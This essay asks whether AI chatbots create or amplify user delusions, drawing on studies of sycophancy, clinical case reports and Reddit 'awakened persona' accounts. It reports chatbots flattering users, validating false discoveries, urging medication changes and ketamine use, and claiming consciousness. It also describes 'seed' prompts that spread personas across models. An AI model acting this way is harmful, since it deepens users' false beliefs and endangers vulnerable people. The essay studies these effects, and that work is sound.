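# Do chatbots create delusions or amplify them? What the answer says about AI persuasion

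## Delusions that develop in conversations with chatbots

Journalists and psychiatrists have described, mostly since 2025, people who believed something false and strange after long conversations with an AI chatbot. Eugene Torres, an accountant in New York, came to think he was living in a simulation, and Allan Brooks, a Canadian father, came to think he had discovered formulas with power over reality. Others have concluded that the chatbot is conscious, divine or in love with them. Often the chatbot agreed with them throughout, but that doesn't show where the belief came from. The chatbot may have led the person to a belief they did not hold and were not already leaning towards, which is *induction*. Or it may have made a belief or tendency the person already had stronger, more elaborate or more likely to lead to action, which is *amplification*.

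People use the answer to whether chatbots create delusions or amplify them to judge how persuasive AI is, assuming that a chatbot that can only amplify must be a fairly weak persuader. The answer also bears on whether the risk is limited to people with a psychiatric history or some other vulnerability, or extends to anyone who talks to a chatbot for long enough. And it affects whether we can learn anything about deliberate misuse from these cases, since someone using an AI system to recruit human helpers would have to rely on one effect or the other.

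### Delusion, psychosis and a disputed name

In *What is AI Psychosis?*, a National Academy of Medicine interview, the Columbia University psychiatrist Ragy Girgis defines psychosis as having at least one of four kinds of symptom: delusions, which are unusual, false and fixed ideas; hallucinations, such as hearing or seeing something that isn't there; disorganised behaviour; and disorganised speech.

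Whether an odd idea counts as a delusion depends a good deal on how the person holds it. Girgis rates conviction from 1 to 100%, and calls an idea a delusion only at 100%. On his account, someone who is 99% sure still has a little doubt, so they have an "attenuated" delusion or just an unusual idea, and most people have a few of those. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), a modelling study of conversations between people and chatbots, also counts preoccupation and distress among the marks of a clinically significant delusion. On either definition, a chatbot could turn an idea someone already has into a clinical delusion.

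The press calls these cases "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. One objection to the term is that "psychosis" implies more symptoms than these cases show. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, examined 17 reported cases with colleagues. He told *Scientific American* ("Truth, Romance and the Divine") that they showed clear delusional beliefs but no hallucinations, disordered thought or other signs of a chronic disorder such as schizophrenia. His colleague James MacCabe called "psychosis" a misnomer in *Wired* in September 2025 and proposed "AI delusional disorder". Delusional disorder is already a diagnosis, for delusions that last a month or more without the other prominent symptoms of psychosis. Morrin's cases came from the media, though, and a newspaper story that mentions no hallucinations is weak evidence that the person had none.

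The term "AI psychosis" also suggests that AI is the cause, much as "amphetamine psychosis" names a drug as the cause. But Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) conclude in *Characterizing the spiral* that no reported case has established this. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but that figure includes signs from any cause. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, a clinical review, treats it as equally plausible that an existing vulnerability leads people to use chatbots heavily, which then makes their condition worse.

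Some writers defend the term "AI psychosis". Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions*, use it as a description and say they are not proposing a new syndrome. Kumari and Otermans (2026), in *Chatbot psychosis*, an editorial in *The British Journal of Psychiatry*, use a close variant and argue that the phenomenon is no longer just a hypothesis. Futurism's *Chatbot on the Brain* grants that the term may be a slight misnomer, but credits it with raising the alarm before there was much research. By contrast, the commentary *AI psychosis is not a new threat* treats the cases as familiar psychopathology in a contemporary form, though it concedes that a machine that can reply makes collusion with a delusion easier.

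A more neutral term is *chatbot-associated delusion*, meaning a delusional belief that arises or worsens alongside heavy chatbot use, whatever the cause. Augustin and colleagues use the similar term "AI-associated delusions", but only for beliefs that user and chatbot actively construct together, so their definition assumes one of the competing answers about the cause.

### Why chatbots agree with their users

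*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate and flatter its user whether or not the user is right. The usual explanation is training on human approval. A language model first learns to predict text, then to imitate example conversations, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. In the third stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. A separate reward model learns from those choices to score any answer, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that score well. If the raters slightly prefer answers that agree with them, the scores will reflect that preference, and optimising for them can amplify it.

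*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when training on human feedback makes a chatbot more likely to agree with a false belief. In the paper's idealised model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how strongly the developer optimises for that score, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have, on average, a larger multiplier than correcting ones. Suppose a chatbot agrees half the time before this training, and every agreeing answer scores one unit higher than every correction. After training, it agrees about 73% of the time if β is 1 and about 95% if β is 3. The rate would change much less for a chatbot that almost never agreed with the false claim before training.

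How much of chatbots' sycophancy comes from preference training is less clear than the usual explanation suggests. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models at each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning but before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training, which raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. Raters' preference for agreeable answers also looks modest. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded the answers that people had chosen in three public datasets. In one, people preferred the more agreeable answer of the pair 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time; in another, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreeable answers was often largest where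 the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that sycophancy includes two behaviours with different origins. Models that have only learned to predict text already defer to a claim in the prompt, and defer more if it is attributed to a professor than to an unreliable source. The habit of dropping a correct answer when the user objects appears mostly later, in the training stages that turn the model into an assistant. This study and the one by Yang and colleagues used small open models, so human approval could still matter more in large commercial ones.

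Chatbots' replies to delusional users can get worse as a chat gets longer. A chatbot generates each reply from the conversation so far, so a false claim left unchallenged at message 20 is still part of the input at message 200. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took real conversation histories from 18 people who had reported delusions and psychological harm, and had other models, some of them newer, write the next reply. When the researchers included 350 more of the earlier messages, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm in users with suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, an extra hundred messages raised the rate of delusion-linked replies by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers allowed for how often the earlier chatbot messages had shown the same behaviour. The team chose the histories because they were harmful,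 so the figures describe how length affects conversations that have already gone wrong and don't measure how often ordinary long chats do.

Memory features carry some of this from one conversation to the next by storing a summary of the user and feeding it to the model at the start of a new chat. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real use from 38 people and asked several models for personal advice with and without such a summary. The summary increased over-agreeable advice by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro and made no significant difference in GPT 5.1. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found the same variation with invented users. Adding a one-paragraph profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models they tested. The average increase was 7 percentage points, but it was only 0.3 in Claude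 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. The companies know that monitoring single replies is the wrong approach. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety updates for risk that emerges gradually over time.

### Catalyst, amplifier, co-author, object

*Beyond artificial intelligence psychosis* (Flathers, Roux and Torous, 2026) offers the most useful classification of the cases so far, sorting them by the role the chatbot plays. The article, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, was written by a software engineer, a person with lived experience of schizophrenia and a psychiatrist.

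| Role | What the chatbot does | Example | Induction or amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Sets off new symptoms in a previously healthy person | A father's question about pi grew into more than 300 hours of conversation and delusions about reality-altering formulas | Induction, in the clearest cases |
| Amplifier | Worsens psychiatric symptoms the person already has | An Australian woman's early psychotic symptoms worsened when a chatbot validated her distorted beliefs | Amplification |
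| Co-author | Helps to develop a harmful narrative | A man breached Windsor Castle with a crossbow after his chatbot companion encouraged his assassination plan | Could be either |
| Object | Becomes what the delusion is about | A Florida man's grief at losing access to his ChatGPT persona ended in a fatal encounter with police | Neither, taken alone |

John Torous, the psychiatrist of the three, thinks catalyst cases are very rare. In the Harvard interview *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?*, he says they are also very hard to prove from media reports, which may leave out a family history of schizophrenia or weeks of lost sleep. Clinicians' counts so far tend to support his view. In October 2026, researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center reported in *JAMA Psychiatry* on 28 patients whose psychotic symptoms had, in their judgement, worsened because of chatbot use. They classed 18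 as amplifier cases and 3 as catalyst cases, according to Lee (2026) in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*.

The last column of the table is approximate because the typology sorts people by their health, which doesn't determine whether a chatbot induced a particular belief. A man with no psychiatric history might privately suspect for years that he is an overlooked genius, then become certain of it after a month with a chatbot. Clinically, the chatbot was a catalyst because his symptoms are new, but it amplified a belief he already had. Conversely, a woman with schizophrenia might pick up an idea from a chatbot that had never occurred to her. Her doctor would record the chatbot as an amplifier, even though it induced the belief.

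The 2021 Windsor Castle case shows why a chatbot's role as co-author is hard to classify as creating or amplifying a delusion. According to Torous, court records showed that the chatbot reinforced the young man's statement that he was an assassin and helped move his plan from idea to action. On that account, the idea was his own and the chatbot made him more likely to act on it, which is a very dangerous form of amplification.

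### Persuasive power and log-odds

*Persuasive power* is the difference a persuader makes to what someone believes or does, compared with what would have happened without the persuader. The comparison is easy to forget when a transcript is full of a chatbot's encouragement. Torous gives the example of a person who is developing schizophrenia and comes to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. That person would probably still develop schizophrenia without the chatbot, so the chatbot has probably made little difference to the illness, even though it is at the centre of the delusion.

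He contrasts this with a patient who is managing an established illness well until a fake romance with a chatbot keeps them up all night and they begin to withdraw from other people. Here the chatbot may have made a large difference, but some of the harm would come from lost sleep rather than persuasion. We can't know how the same patient would have done without the chatbot, so any estimate of its effect in a single case is partly a guess. Measuring the effect properly requires comparing groups of people who talk to the chatbot with groups who don't.

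Percentages are a poor scale for measuring changes in belief near 0% or 100%, and the usual alternative is *log-odds*. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. At 50% the odds are 1 to 1 and the log-odds are 0. At 99% the odds are 99 to 1 and the log-odds are about 4.6, and at 1% the log-odds are about −4.6.

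On this scale, evidence of a given strength always adds the same amount. Evidence that is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false multiplies the odds by ten, which adds about 2.3. That would move a person from 1% to about 9%, from 50% to about 91%, or from 99% to about 99.9%. The last rise is only about 0.9 percentage points, although the evidence is equally strong in all three cases.

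Yao and colleagues use the same scale on language models. They measure how strongly a model favors its own answer over an alternative, then how much a user's claim reduces that lead. The model can switch to the alternative only if the claim eliminates the lead, so a count of switched answers doesn't distinguish strong pushes from weakly held answers. Similarly, when a person changes their mind during a long chat, the change alone doesn't show whether the chatbot pushed hard or the person's original view was weakly held.

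Girgis's threshold for a delusion is awkward here because a conviction of exactly 100% has infinite log-odds. No finite amount of evidence could bring a person to that conviction or back from it. Taken literally, his definition means that argument cannot affect a delusion, which is roughly what psychiatrists mean when they call a belief fixed.

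## The view that chatbots amplify what users bring

Several psychiatrists who have treated or studied these patients think the chatbot amplified something the patient already had. This could be an illness or a risk of one, or only a private suspicion or a liking for strange theories. Their evidence is a general model of psychosis, their own clinical experience, and the long history of delusions about machines.

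### A predisposition and a stressor

In the *stress-vulnerability model*, which Zubin and Spring set out in 1977, psychosis begins when stress exceeds what a vulnerable person can adapt to. The vulnerability might come from genes, early brain development, childhood trauma or habits of thought. In later versions, long or repeated stress can also lower the threshold for symptoms.

As a rough illustration, suppose everyone has a vulnerability score and a stress score, and psychosis begins when the two add up to more than 10. Someone with a vulnerability of 8 becomes ill under a stress of 3, while someone with a vulnerability of 2 would need a stress above 8. If heavy chatbot use adds 3 to each user's stress, only people who were already near the limit will become ill, and most heavy users will be fine.

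Hudon and Stip apply the model to chatbots. A chatbot is available all night and responds to emotion, so it can keep a person agitated and awake. It can also replace friends who would have contradicted the person. Hudon and Stip make no causal claim, but they propose recording how many hours people use chatbots and how often at night, then testing whether the same amount of use does more harm to people with a history of trauma, poor sleep or mildly psychosis-like traits. Little research of this kind exists so far. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and one tested chatbots on simulated users.

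The scoping review also suggests how the illness could come first. People in the early stages of a first psychotic episode often use search engines to ask about their delusional perceptions, and many people now ask a chatbot instead. Heavy chatbot use may therefore be an early sign of the illness in some patients, and even a complete chat log would start too late to show how it began.

However, the model doesn't imply that vulnerable people are rare. Even the person with a score of 2 in the illustration has a limit, and months of isolation and lost sleep might bring them to it. To show that the risk is confined to an unusual group, proponents of the amplification view need evidence that the people in these cases were unusually vulnerable beforehand.

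### What clinicians report

Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, wrote on X in August 2025 about 12 people who had been hospitalized. Dupré, in *Research Psychiatrist Warns He's Seeing a Wave of AI Psychosis*, quotes him as saying that they had lost touch with reality "because of AI". But Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they're probably making it worse* quotes him that same month as saying, "A.I. isn't causing psychosis. People come in with vulnerabilities." Many of the 12 had risk factors such as mental illness, substance use, pregnancy or infection, and all had recently used a chatbot obsessively. Sakata thinks the chatbots accelerated their episodes and made them more severe. He told *The Wall Street Journal*, in a passage that the AI Incident Database reproduces, that the technology "might not introduce the delusion" but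 reflects it back to the person as truth.

Twelve inpatients is a small sample. Sakata found earlier risk factors in many of them, but not all, and his list includes pregnancy and infection, which many healthy people experience at some point. He also described only people ill enough to be hospitalized, so his sample would not include someone who spent a month convinced of a false discovery and then recovered at home.

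John Torous, who specialises in treating psychosis, read the press stories and expected a wave of patients at his clinic in Boston. In his Harvard interview, he says that the wave never came and that doctors in emergency departments and outpatient clinics see something very different from what the press describes. Hamilton Morrin made a similar argument about hospitals worldwide, reported in *AI psychosis sees users ‘co-creating delusions with technology’* (Robarts, 2025). He said that if chatbots caused psychosis out of nowhere, hospitals would be seeing massive increases in patients, and they weren't.

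This is good evidence against a common effect but only weak evidence against a rare one. Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* roughly estimates from a survey that full AI psychosis in people with no known risk factors occurs at a rate of about 1 in 100,000 a year. At that rate, a hospital serving half a million people would see about five such patients a year, and its staff could easily miss them among their other patients.

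They would be even easier to miss if nobody asked about chatbots. Torous says that patients don't come to hospital saying that AI caused their illness, but people with delusions often don't think they are ill at all. Other clinicians do see a problem. More than 100 therapists and psychiatrists told *The New York Times* about their experiences with patients' chatbot use, most of them negative, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026). That report describes problems "created or worsened" by chatbots, so it is unclear how many were new.

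The closest thing to a review of the cases is *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026), which covers about 15 cases, drawing on case reports, press accounts and early research. The conversations often began with practical tasks and escalated into fixation, and the chatbot's agreement and memory features strengthened the person's conviction. Morrin and colleagues conclude that the evidence so far indicates "reinforcement of delusional beliefs rather than induction of de novo schizophrenia" (schizophrenia that starts from nothing).

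A chatbot could give someone a delusion they had never been drawn to without giving them schizophrenia, which is a much broader and usually longer illness. The cases Morrin examined seemed to lack schizophrenia's other symptoms, so the absence of new schizophrenia is weak evidence about where the delusions came from. Morrin's group also treats the chatbot as more than a passive amplifier. Its paper in *The Lancet Psychiatry*, *Artificial intelligence-associated delusions and large language models*, lists "mechanisms of delusion co-creation" in its subtitle.

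### Two centuries of delusions about machines

People with psychosis have long incorporated the newest technology into their delusions. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (Bokhari, Osman and colleagues, 2026) traces the pattern back to 1810, when John Haslam described James Tilly Matthews, a patient who believed that an "air loom" was controlling him with magnetically charged gases. In 1919 Victor Tausk wrote about patients who blamed their thoughts, movements and bodily sensations on an "influencing machine", which they imagined used the most advanced technology of their day.

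Hospital records show the same thing on a larger scale. In a sample of 120 Slovenian patients from 1881 to 2000, delusions of outside influence and control became significantly more common after radio and television arrived. At an American clinic between 2016 and 2024, 104 of the 201 patients with delusions had at least one about technology, and the odds of having one rose by about 15% a year.

Psychiatrists use the term *pathoplasticity* to mean that culture shapes what a delusion is about, while the underlying illness has other causes. The most telling evidence is that some patients had delusions about the internet although they had never used it. They must have picked up the theme from the culture around them.

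In *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, the psychologists Per Carlbring and Gerhard Andersson see delusions involving chatbots as a continuation of those in earlier decades, when patients thought the radio or television was sending them messages. Torous makes the same comparison and adds that no one would reasonably say that radio or television causes psychosis.

The historical records can't establish whether a technology made more people ill, because they cover only people who were already patients. They show what those patients had delusions about. A few cases also fit the amplification view poorly. One Israeli series describes three previously well people who developed psychosis in connection with internet use, with loneliness and inexperience with technology as likely risk factors. Bokhari and colleagues also acknowledge that the argument can become circular, because any new technological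 theme seems to confirm it. A proper test would predict in advance which themes will appear or disappear with which technologies, and they found no study that had tried this.

### Hidden eccentrics

Other users may bring an eccentric idea rather than an illness. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a relative who thinks the usual theory of evolution cannot work. His replacement, "noctogenesis", patches Darwinism with ideas from an interpretation of quantum mechanics. The relative is happily married, retired after running a successful business, and shows no sign of mental illness. He doesn't bring up the theory unless someone else does.

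The relative dropped the subject for years, or at least stopped mentioning it to Alexander, then went back to work on it, apparently with the help of chatbots. They made his old theory much easier to research and write about, but Alexander says he would have thought they had caused it if he had known the man less well.

Alexander thinks there must be millions of people like this. Some of them apply to his grants programme, where people with decent jobs propose perpetual motion machines or an app that will bring world peace. Usually only their families know about these ideas. A chatbot makes such projects easier to pursue and gives people a companion that always agrees with them. If he is right about the numbers, chatbots could bring many long-held eccentric ideas into the open within a year or two, which would look to outsiders like a wave of new delusions.

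Alexander also has a tentative explanation, based on bipolar disorder, of how eccentricity could become illness. Most people are more tired after a night without sleep, but a few become less tired, sleep even less the next night, and can spiral into mania. He suggests that delusions might reinforce themselves in a similar way. A chatbot makes someone's odd idea slightly more convincing, the excitement keeps them awake, and lack of sleep muddles their thinking, so the next idea is stranger. If so, the chatbot's influence could be small even when the person ends up in hospital, so the severity of a case would be a poor guide to how persuasive the chatbot was.

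The relative's story shows that an outsider can easily think a chatbot created a delusion that it only amplified. But we can't infer from it how often this has happened in the reported cases, because reporters rarely know their subjects as well as Alexander knows his family.

Alexander's theory also allows for large effects on fairly ordinary people. He thinks some users had at most a very weak tendency towards odd beliefs, which would never have surfaced without the chatbot. On his account, most of us reject absurd ideas because they feel absurd and our friends would laugh, and few of us have worked out why they are false. His example is a television hoax from the last days of the Soviet Union, in which the performance artist Sergey Kuryokhin argued that Lenin had eaten so many mushrooms that he became one. By one estimate, millions of viewers believed it, though presumably very few of them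 were already inclined to.

### What amplification would imply about persuasion

People have drawn opposite lessons about AI persuasion from these cases. In the discussion of *Take precautionary measures against superhuman AI persuasion*, one writer sees weak evidence that ChatGPT "seemingly tries to induce psychosis" under some conditions. Another suspects that such awe at chatbots is misdirected, since people can bring on psychosis in themselves, as various cults have shown.

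The amplification view supports scepticism about AI persuasion. If chatbots only amplify delusions, the users supplied most of the belief and the chatbot only had to agree, which takes little skill. The same agreement would have had little effect on someone who wasn't already prone to such beliefs. The cases would then be weak evidence that an AI could talk an ordinary person into believing or doing something new. *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* is also sceptical, though mainly because research on human persuasion suggests that changing people's minds quickly and reliably is hard. It notes that people often cite AI psychosis to show how easily AI can influence someone, but judges that extreme persuasion of individuals is unlikely to be a serious threat for now.

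The inference is flawed because an effect can depend on a predisposition and still be large. Sakata himself compares chatbots to cigarettes, which don't give every smoker lung cancer but do raise the risk. Cigarettes are a major cause of the disease even though smokers differ in how susceptible they are.

Suppose that among 100,000 people with a strong predisposition, 100 would have a psychotic episode in a given year without chatbots, and 300 would have one with them. All 300 were predisposed, as the amplification view says, yet 200 of them would otherwise have stayed well that year. A psychiatrist who took careful histories would find earlier risk factors in every patient, whether chatbots had added 200 episodes or none. So histories like those of Sakata's patients can show who is at risk, but not how much the chatbot added.

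The comparison with radio and television fails because neither could reply. A man who thought the newsreader was sending him messages had to find them in a broadcast that was the same for everyone. A chatbot answers his questions, often in terms that fit his suspicion, and he can base his next question on the answer. Morrin describes the change as one from delusions about technology to delusions with it.

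It also affects treatment. Torous says he can convincingly tell a patient that the television isn't talking to them. With a chatbot, he would have to agree that it did talk to them and then convince them that what it said was wrong.

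## The view that chatbots give users beliefs they did not hold

If the amplification view is right, a careful look at any case should reveal an earlier illness or an earlier version of the belief. People who think chatbots can create delusions cite users for whom both are hard to find. They also cite odd ideas that many strangers reported at about the same time, and chatbots that supplied names, plans and missions nobody had proposed.

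### A first psychosis at 26

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, San Francisco, describes one of the first detailed clinical cases. "Ms. A", a 26-year-old medical professional, had never had psychosis or mania. She had worked with language models and knew how they functioned, but she had never used a chatbot. She started using GPT-4o after a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call. Some of her requests were mundane, but in others she looked for an AI version of her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier. She thought he might have made one and that she was "supposed to find" it.

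During a second sleepless night, she gave the chatbot more details about her brother and urged it to use "magical realism energy" to unlock information. It warned her that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online and told her that emerging "digital resurrection tools" could let her build an AI that sounded like him. As she became more convinced, it told her she wasn't crazy and was "at the edge of something".

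Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated, speaking fast and jumping between ideas. She believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Her doctors stopped her stimulant, tapered her antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics. Her delusions went away completely on the third, cariprazine, which she took with a sedative for sleep, and she went home after seven days. The doctors diagnosed an unspecified psychosis and had not yet ruled out bipolar disorder.

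Her outpatient psychiatrist stopped the cariprazine and restarted the other two drugs, and she resumed long conversations with ChatGPT, which she named Alfred. Three months later, after she lost sleep while travelling by air, the psychosis returned. She again believed she was in contact with her brother, and also that ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone. She went back on cariprazine and left hospital after three days without lasting delusions.

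Pierre and colleagues conclude that delusions can begin during immersive chatbot use in someone with no history of psychosis, and the case shows this. They also list several risk factors: the prescription stimulant, lost sleep, earlier depression and anxiety, and what Ms. A called a longstanding tendency to "magical thinking". They suggest that immersion and "deification", treating the chatbot as something like a higher power, may be warning signs.

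The case is weaker evidence that the chatbot gave her the belief. She went looking for an AI version of her brother, and the chatbot partly corrected her. She had lost sleep before she opened it. By the time of the relapse she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", while the stimulant and the lost sleep were the same as before. Ms. A's history fits all three possible relationships between chatbot use and psychosis that Karthik Sarma, one of her doctors, describes in López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Heavy chatbot use might be a symptom, as taking a lot of showers is for one of his patients when becoming manic. It might bring on psychosis in someone who would otherwise never have had it. Or it might make an illness that was coming anyway start earlier or become more severe.

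Larger samples don't settle this either. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61% of the cases in the Vanderbilt study involved patients in a first episode of psychosis. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) covers 185 reports of harm, of which 44.9% involved a suspected new mental illness and 11.4% a suspected worsening of an old one. But everyone who develops schizophrenia has a first episode at some point, often in their twenties, and many will now be using a chatbot when it happens. Someone with no earlier diagnosis may still have had a strong predisposition that nobody had noticed.

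### Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks

Eugene Torres had no recorded history of mental illness. eWeek's *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink*, which summarises a *New York Times* investigation, describes him as a 42-year-old accountant who used ChatGPT for routine office tasks. He then began asking it about simulation theory, the idea that reality is an illusion controlled by an outside intelligence. The chatbot told him he was one of the "Breakers", souls placed in false systems to wake them from within. It suggested that he leave his friends and family and change his medications, and it called ketamine a "temporary pattern liberator". He came to believe that he could bend reality and escape. He later confronted the chatbot about what it had told him.

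John Gruber (2025), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, thinks the *Times* presented a lot of evidence that ChatGPT fed Torres's delusions and none that it caused them. Torres brought up the simulation himself, and Gruber doubts that a man taking sleeping pills, anti-anxiety medication and ketamine was entirely stable to begin with.

Gruber is right about who raised the subject, but plenty of people wonder whether we live in a simulation without concluding that they themselves can escape it. That conclusion, and the role of Breaker, went well beyond a question about simulation theory. So many people take sleeping pills and anti-anxiety drugs that their use is weak evidence of who will become psychotic. Ketamine is a better reason to doubt that the chatbot created the belief, because the drug can cause dissociation and strange beliefs on its own.

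Allan Brooks is a stronger example, partly because he kept the whole conversation, which Fortune (2025) puts at more than a million words. *Man vs. Machine*, a profile in *Toronto Life* (Milton, 2026), follows the conversation from the beginning. Brooks worked as a recruiter and had dropped out of high school. On 6 May 2025 he watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, and that night he asked ChatGPT what mathematicians are really finding when they find more digits.

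The mathematical idea was his. He remarked that ordinary maths seemed like a "2D approach to a 4D world", then wondered whether numbers might change over time. He offered these as idle thoughts, but the chatbot treated them as important. Within 36 messages, it wrote that the most advanced thinkers in physics were only beginning to say what he was saying. When he objected that he hadn't finished high school, it brought up Leonardo da Vinci's lack of formal education.

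Most of what followed also came from the chatbot. It named the theory "chronoarithmics" and suggested trying it on the knapsack problem, a puzzle about packing the most valuable set of items into a limited space. When Brooks asked what else his maths could do, it proposed cryptography. It soon told him that they had broken modern encryption and that he should warn the authorities. On 15 May he wrote to the US National Security Agency and Canada's federal police, among others. At the chatbot's suggestion, he added "independent cryptography researcher" to his LinkedIn profile.

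Brooks told Michigan Public (2026) that he had no earlier mental health problems. Milton reports that Brooks had always felt capable of more, and that he told the chatbot he had always felt destined for something greater. That is a predisposition of a sort, but a large part of the population probably feels the same way. Four old friends reacted with enthusiasm to screenshots of the early exchanges, so he wasn't the only one to find the theory plausible. The order of events also matters. Ms. A had lost sleep before her first chat, whereas Brooks began sleeping badly and smoking cannabis heavily after he had come to believe the theory.

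His belief ended in an unusual way for a delusion. Almost all the experts he contacted ignored him, and he began to doubt the theory. He had already described it to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which replied that he would be a modern Einstein if it were viable. On 24 May he asked again, more neutrally, and Gemini put his odds of being right at close to 0%. He spent half an hour pasting each chatbot's replies into the other, and by the end he no longer believed any of it.

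It's doubtful that Brooks ever had a delusion by Girgis's strict definition, which requires complete conviction. He repeatedly asked the chatbot whether he was deluded, and he gave up the theory when a source he trusted argued against it. Contradiction alone wasn't enough, since his brother had told him to snap out of it and hadn't changed his mind. Still, the belief looks a lot like an ordinary mistake by someone who had relied on ChatGPT for years, asked it a question whose answer he couldn't check, and got a confident wrong answer for three weeks. His case is better evidence for induction than Ms. A's because we don't need a hidden illness to explain it.

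### Spirals and awakened personas

One person's story can nearly always be traced to something in their past, but this is harder when many strangers report the same strange ideas. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Adele Lopez, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a search by hand through hundreds and possibly thousands of Reddit accounts whose owners said that they had "awakened" their chatbot or that an entity had emerged from it. The entity was a *persona*, a character with a name and a consistent manner that the chatbot keeps up in conversation.

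The personas shared very specific interests. They wrote about recursion, awakening, an inner flame, and spirals, which they treated as a symbol of consciousness and of unity among AIs. They often decorated their messages with alchemical symbols and gave the user a title such as "Flamebearer". Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025, a few after that, and a sudden rise at the start of April. Nearly all of them were traceable to ChatGPT, and probably to GPT-4o. Lopez suspects that an update OpenAI released on 27 March caused the rise.

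The users then did a lot for these personas. A typical user joined Reddit to introduce the persona and posted a long manifesto it had written. Posts about the account's earlier interests faded out. Many users wrote and shared "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", files that describe one particular persona so that it can be revived later or on another company's model. Some founded forums and websites, or campaigned for AI rights. Some hoped that developers would train future models on their texts. By the summer, chatbots were writing almost everything that some accounts posted, and pairs of users were relaying messages between their personas. Lopez thinks most of these people were not psychotic.

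The argument for induction is that strangers who arrive at the same odd ideas probably got them from the same source. Suppose one person in a thousand would come to treat the spiral as sacred on their own. The chance that two strangers would both do so is one in a million. If a chatbot leads one user in five to the idea, the chance for two users is one in 25, which is 40,000 times higher. With hundreds of such people, the chance that each of them came up with the idea independently is negligible.

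### Did the users copy one another?

That arithmetic would give the same result if the strangers read the same forum. Some copying certainly happened. In the few full transcripts Lopez found, the user had often started with a seed from the internet. One commenter on the post, who describes months in a sleepless, grandiose, trance-like state, had heard about personas beforehand and set out to study them. The commenter also condensed one persona into a short text that brought it back in several other companies' models.

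Still, some evidence suggests that the content comes from the models. Lopez tried a few of the seeds on GPT-5, and about half produced the expected kind of persona. If a short prompt can do that, most of the content was probably in the model already. Another commenter compares seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold without passing on much information. The themes also predate the Reddit forums. John David Pressman replied to Lopez with an example from September 2023, in which an open model called LLaMA 2 interrupted a story to describe how it was producing text. When he and his friends experimented with such models, they had repeatedly encountered recursion, strange loops and dreams within simulations.

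GPT-4o could also bring up its own consciousness. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots in conversations with delusional themes, includes a rater's note that GPT-4o "claimed consciousness" and told the user to "stay with me". According to the notes on GPT-5, it avoided any such claim and calmed the user down in one conversation, but in another it redirected the user and reinforced the delusion in the same sentence. AI consciousness was also the most common theme in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, appearing in 47 of 102 reports with clear delusions. This theme is weaker evidence for a common source than the spirals are, because people have spent decades learning from films and novels to expect conscious machines.

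The best evidence against copying may be a case Lopez doesn't mention. *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (Bond, 2026) describes Micky Small, a 53-year-old screenwriter in California who used GPT-4o for her scripts. Around early April 2025, when Lopez saw the sudden rise, the chatbot told her that she had created a way for it to communicate with her and that it had been with her "through lifetimes". It named itself Solara and told her that she was living in "spiral time", where past, present and future happen at once. Small seems to have learned only that summer, from news stories, that similar things had happened to others.

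So the models probably supplied much of the shared content. Commenters on Lopez's post point out that the models didn't invent it from nothing. Some themes resemble internet horror fiction, which is presumably in the training data, and others resemble earlier public episodes with chatbots that seemed self-aware. Users have read some of the same stories, which may partly explain why the texts appeal to them.

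### Does posting a text show belief in it?

Lopez's evidence consists mainly of texts, and a commenter who writes as nostalgebraist objects that texts don't show what the users believed. He asks readers to imagine an account of Christianity that describes it as an unusual kind of writing that gets people to build large halls and read aloud in them, without mentioning that Christians think it is true. If a user thinks a persona is a sentient being in trouble, posting its manifesto is an understandable act of misguided altruism, and the important question is how the user came to believe that.

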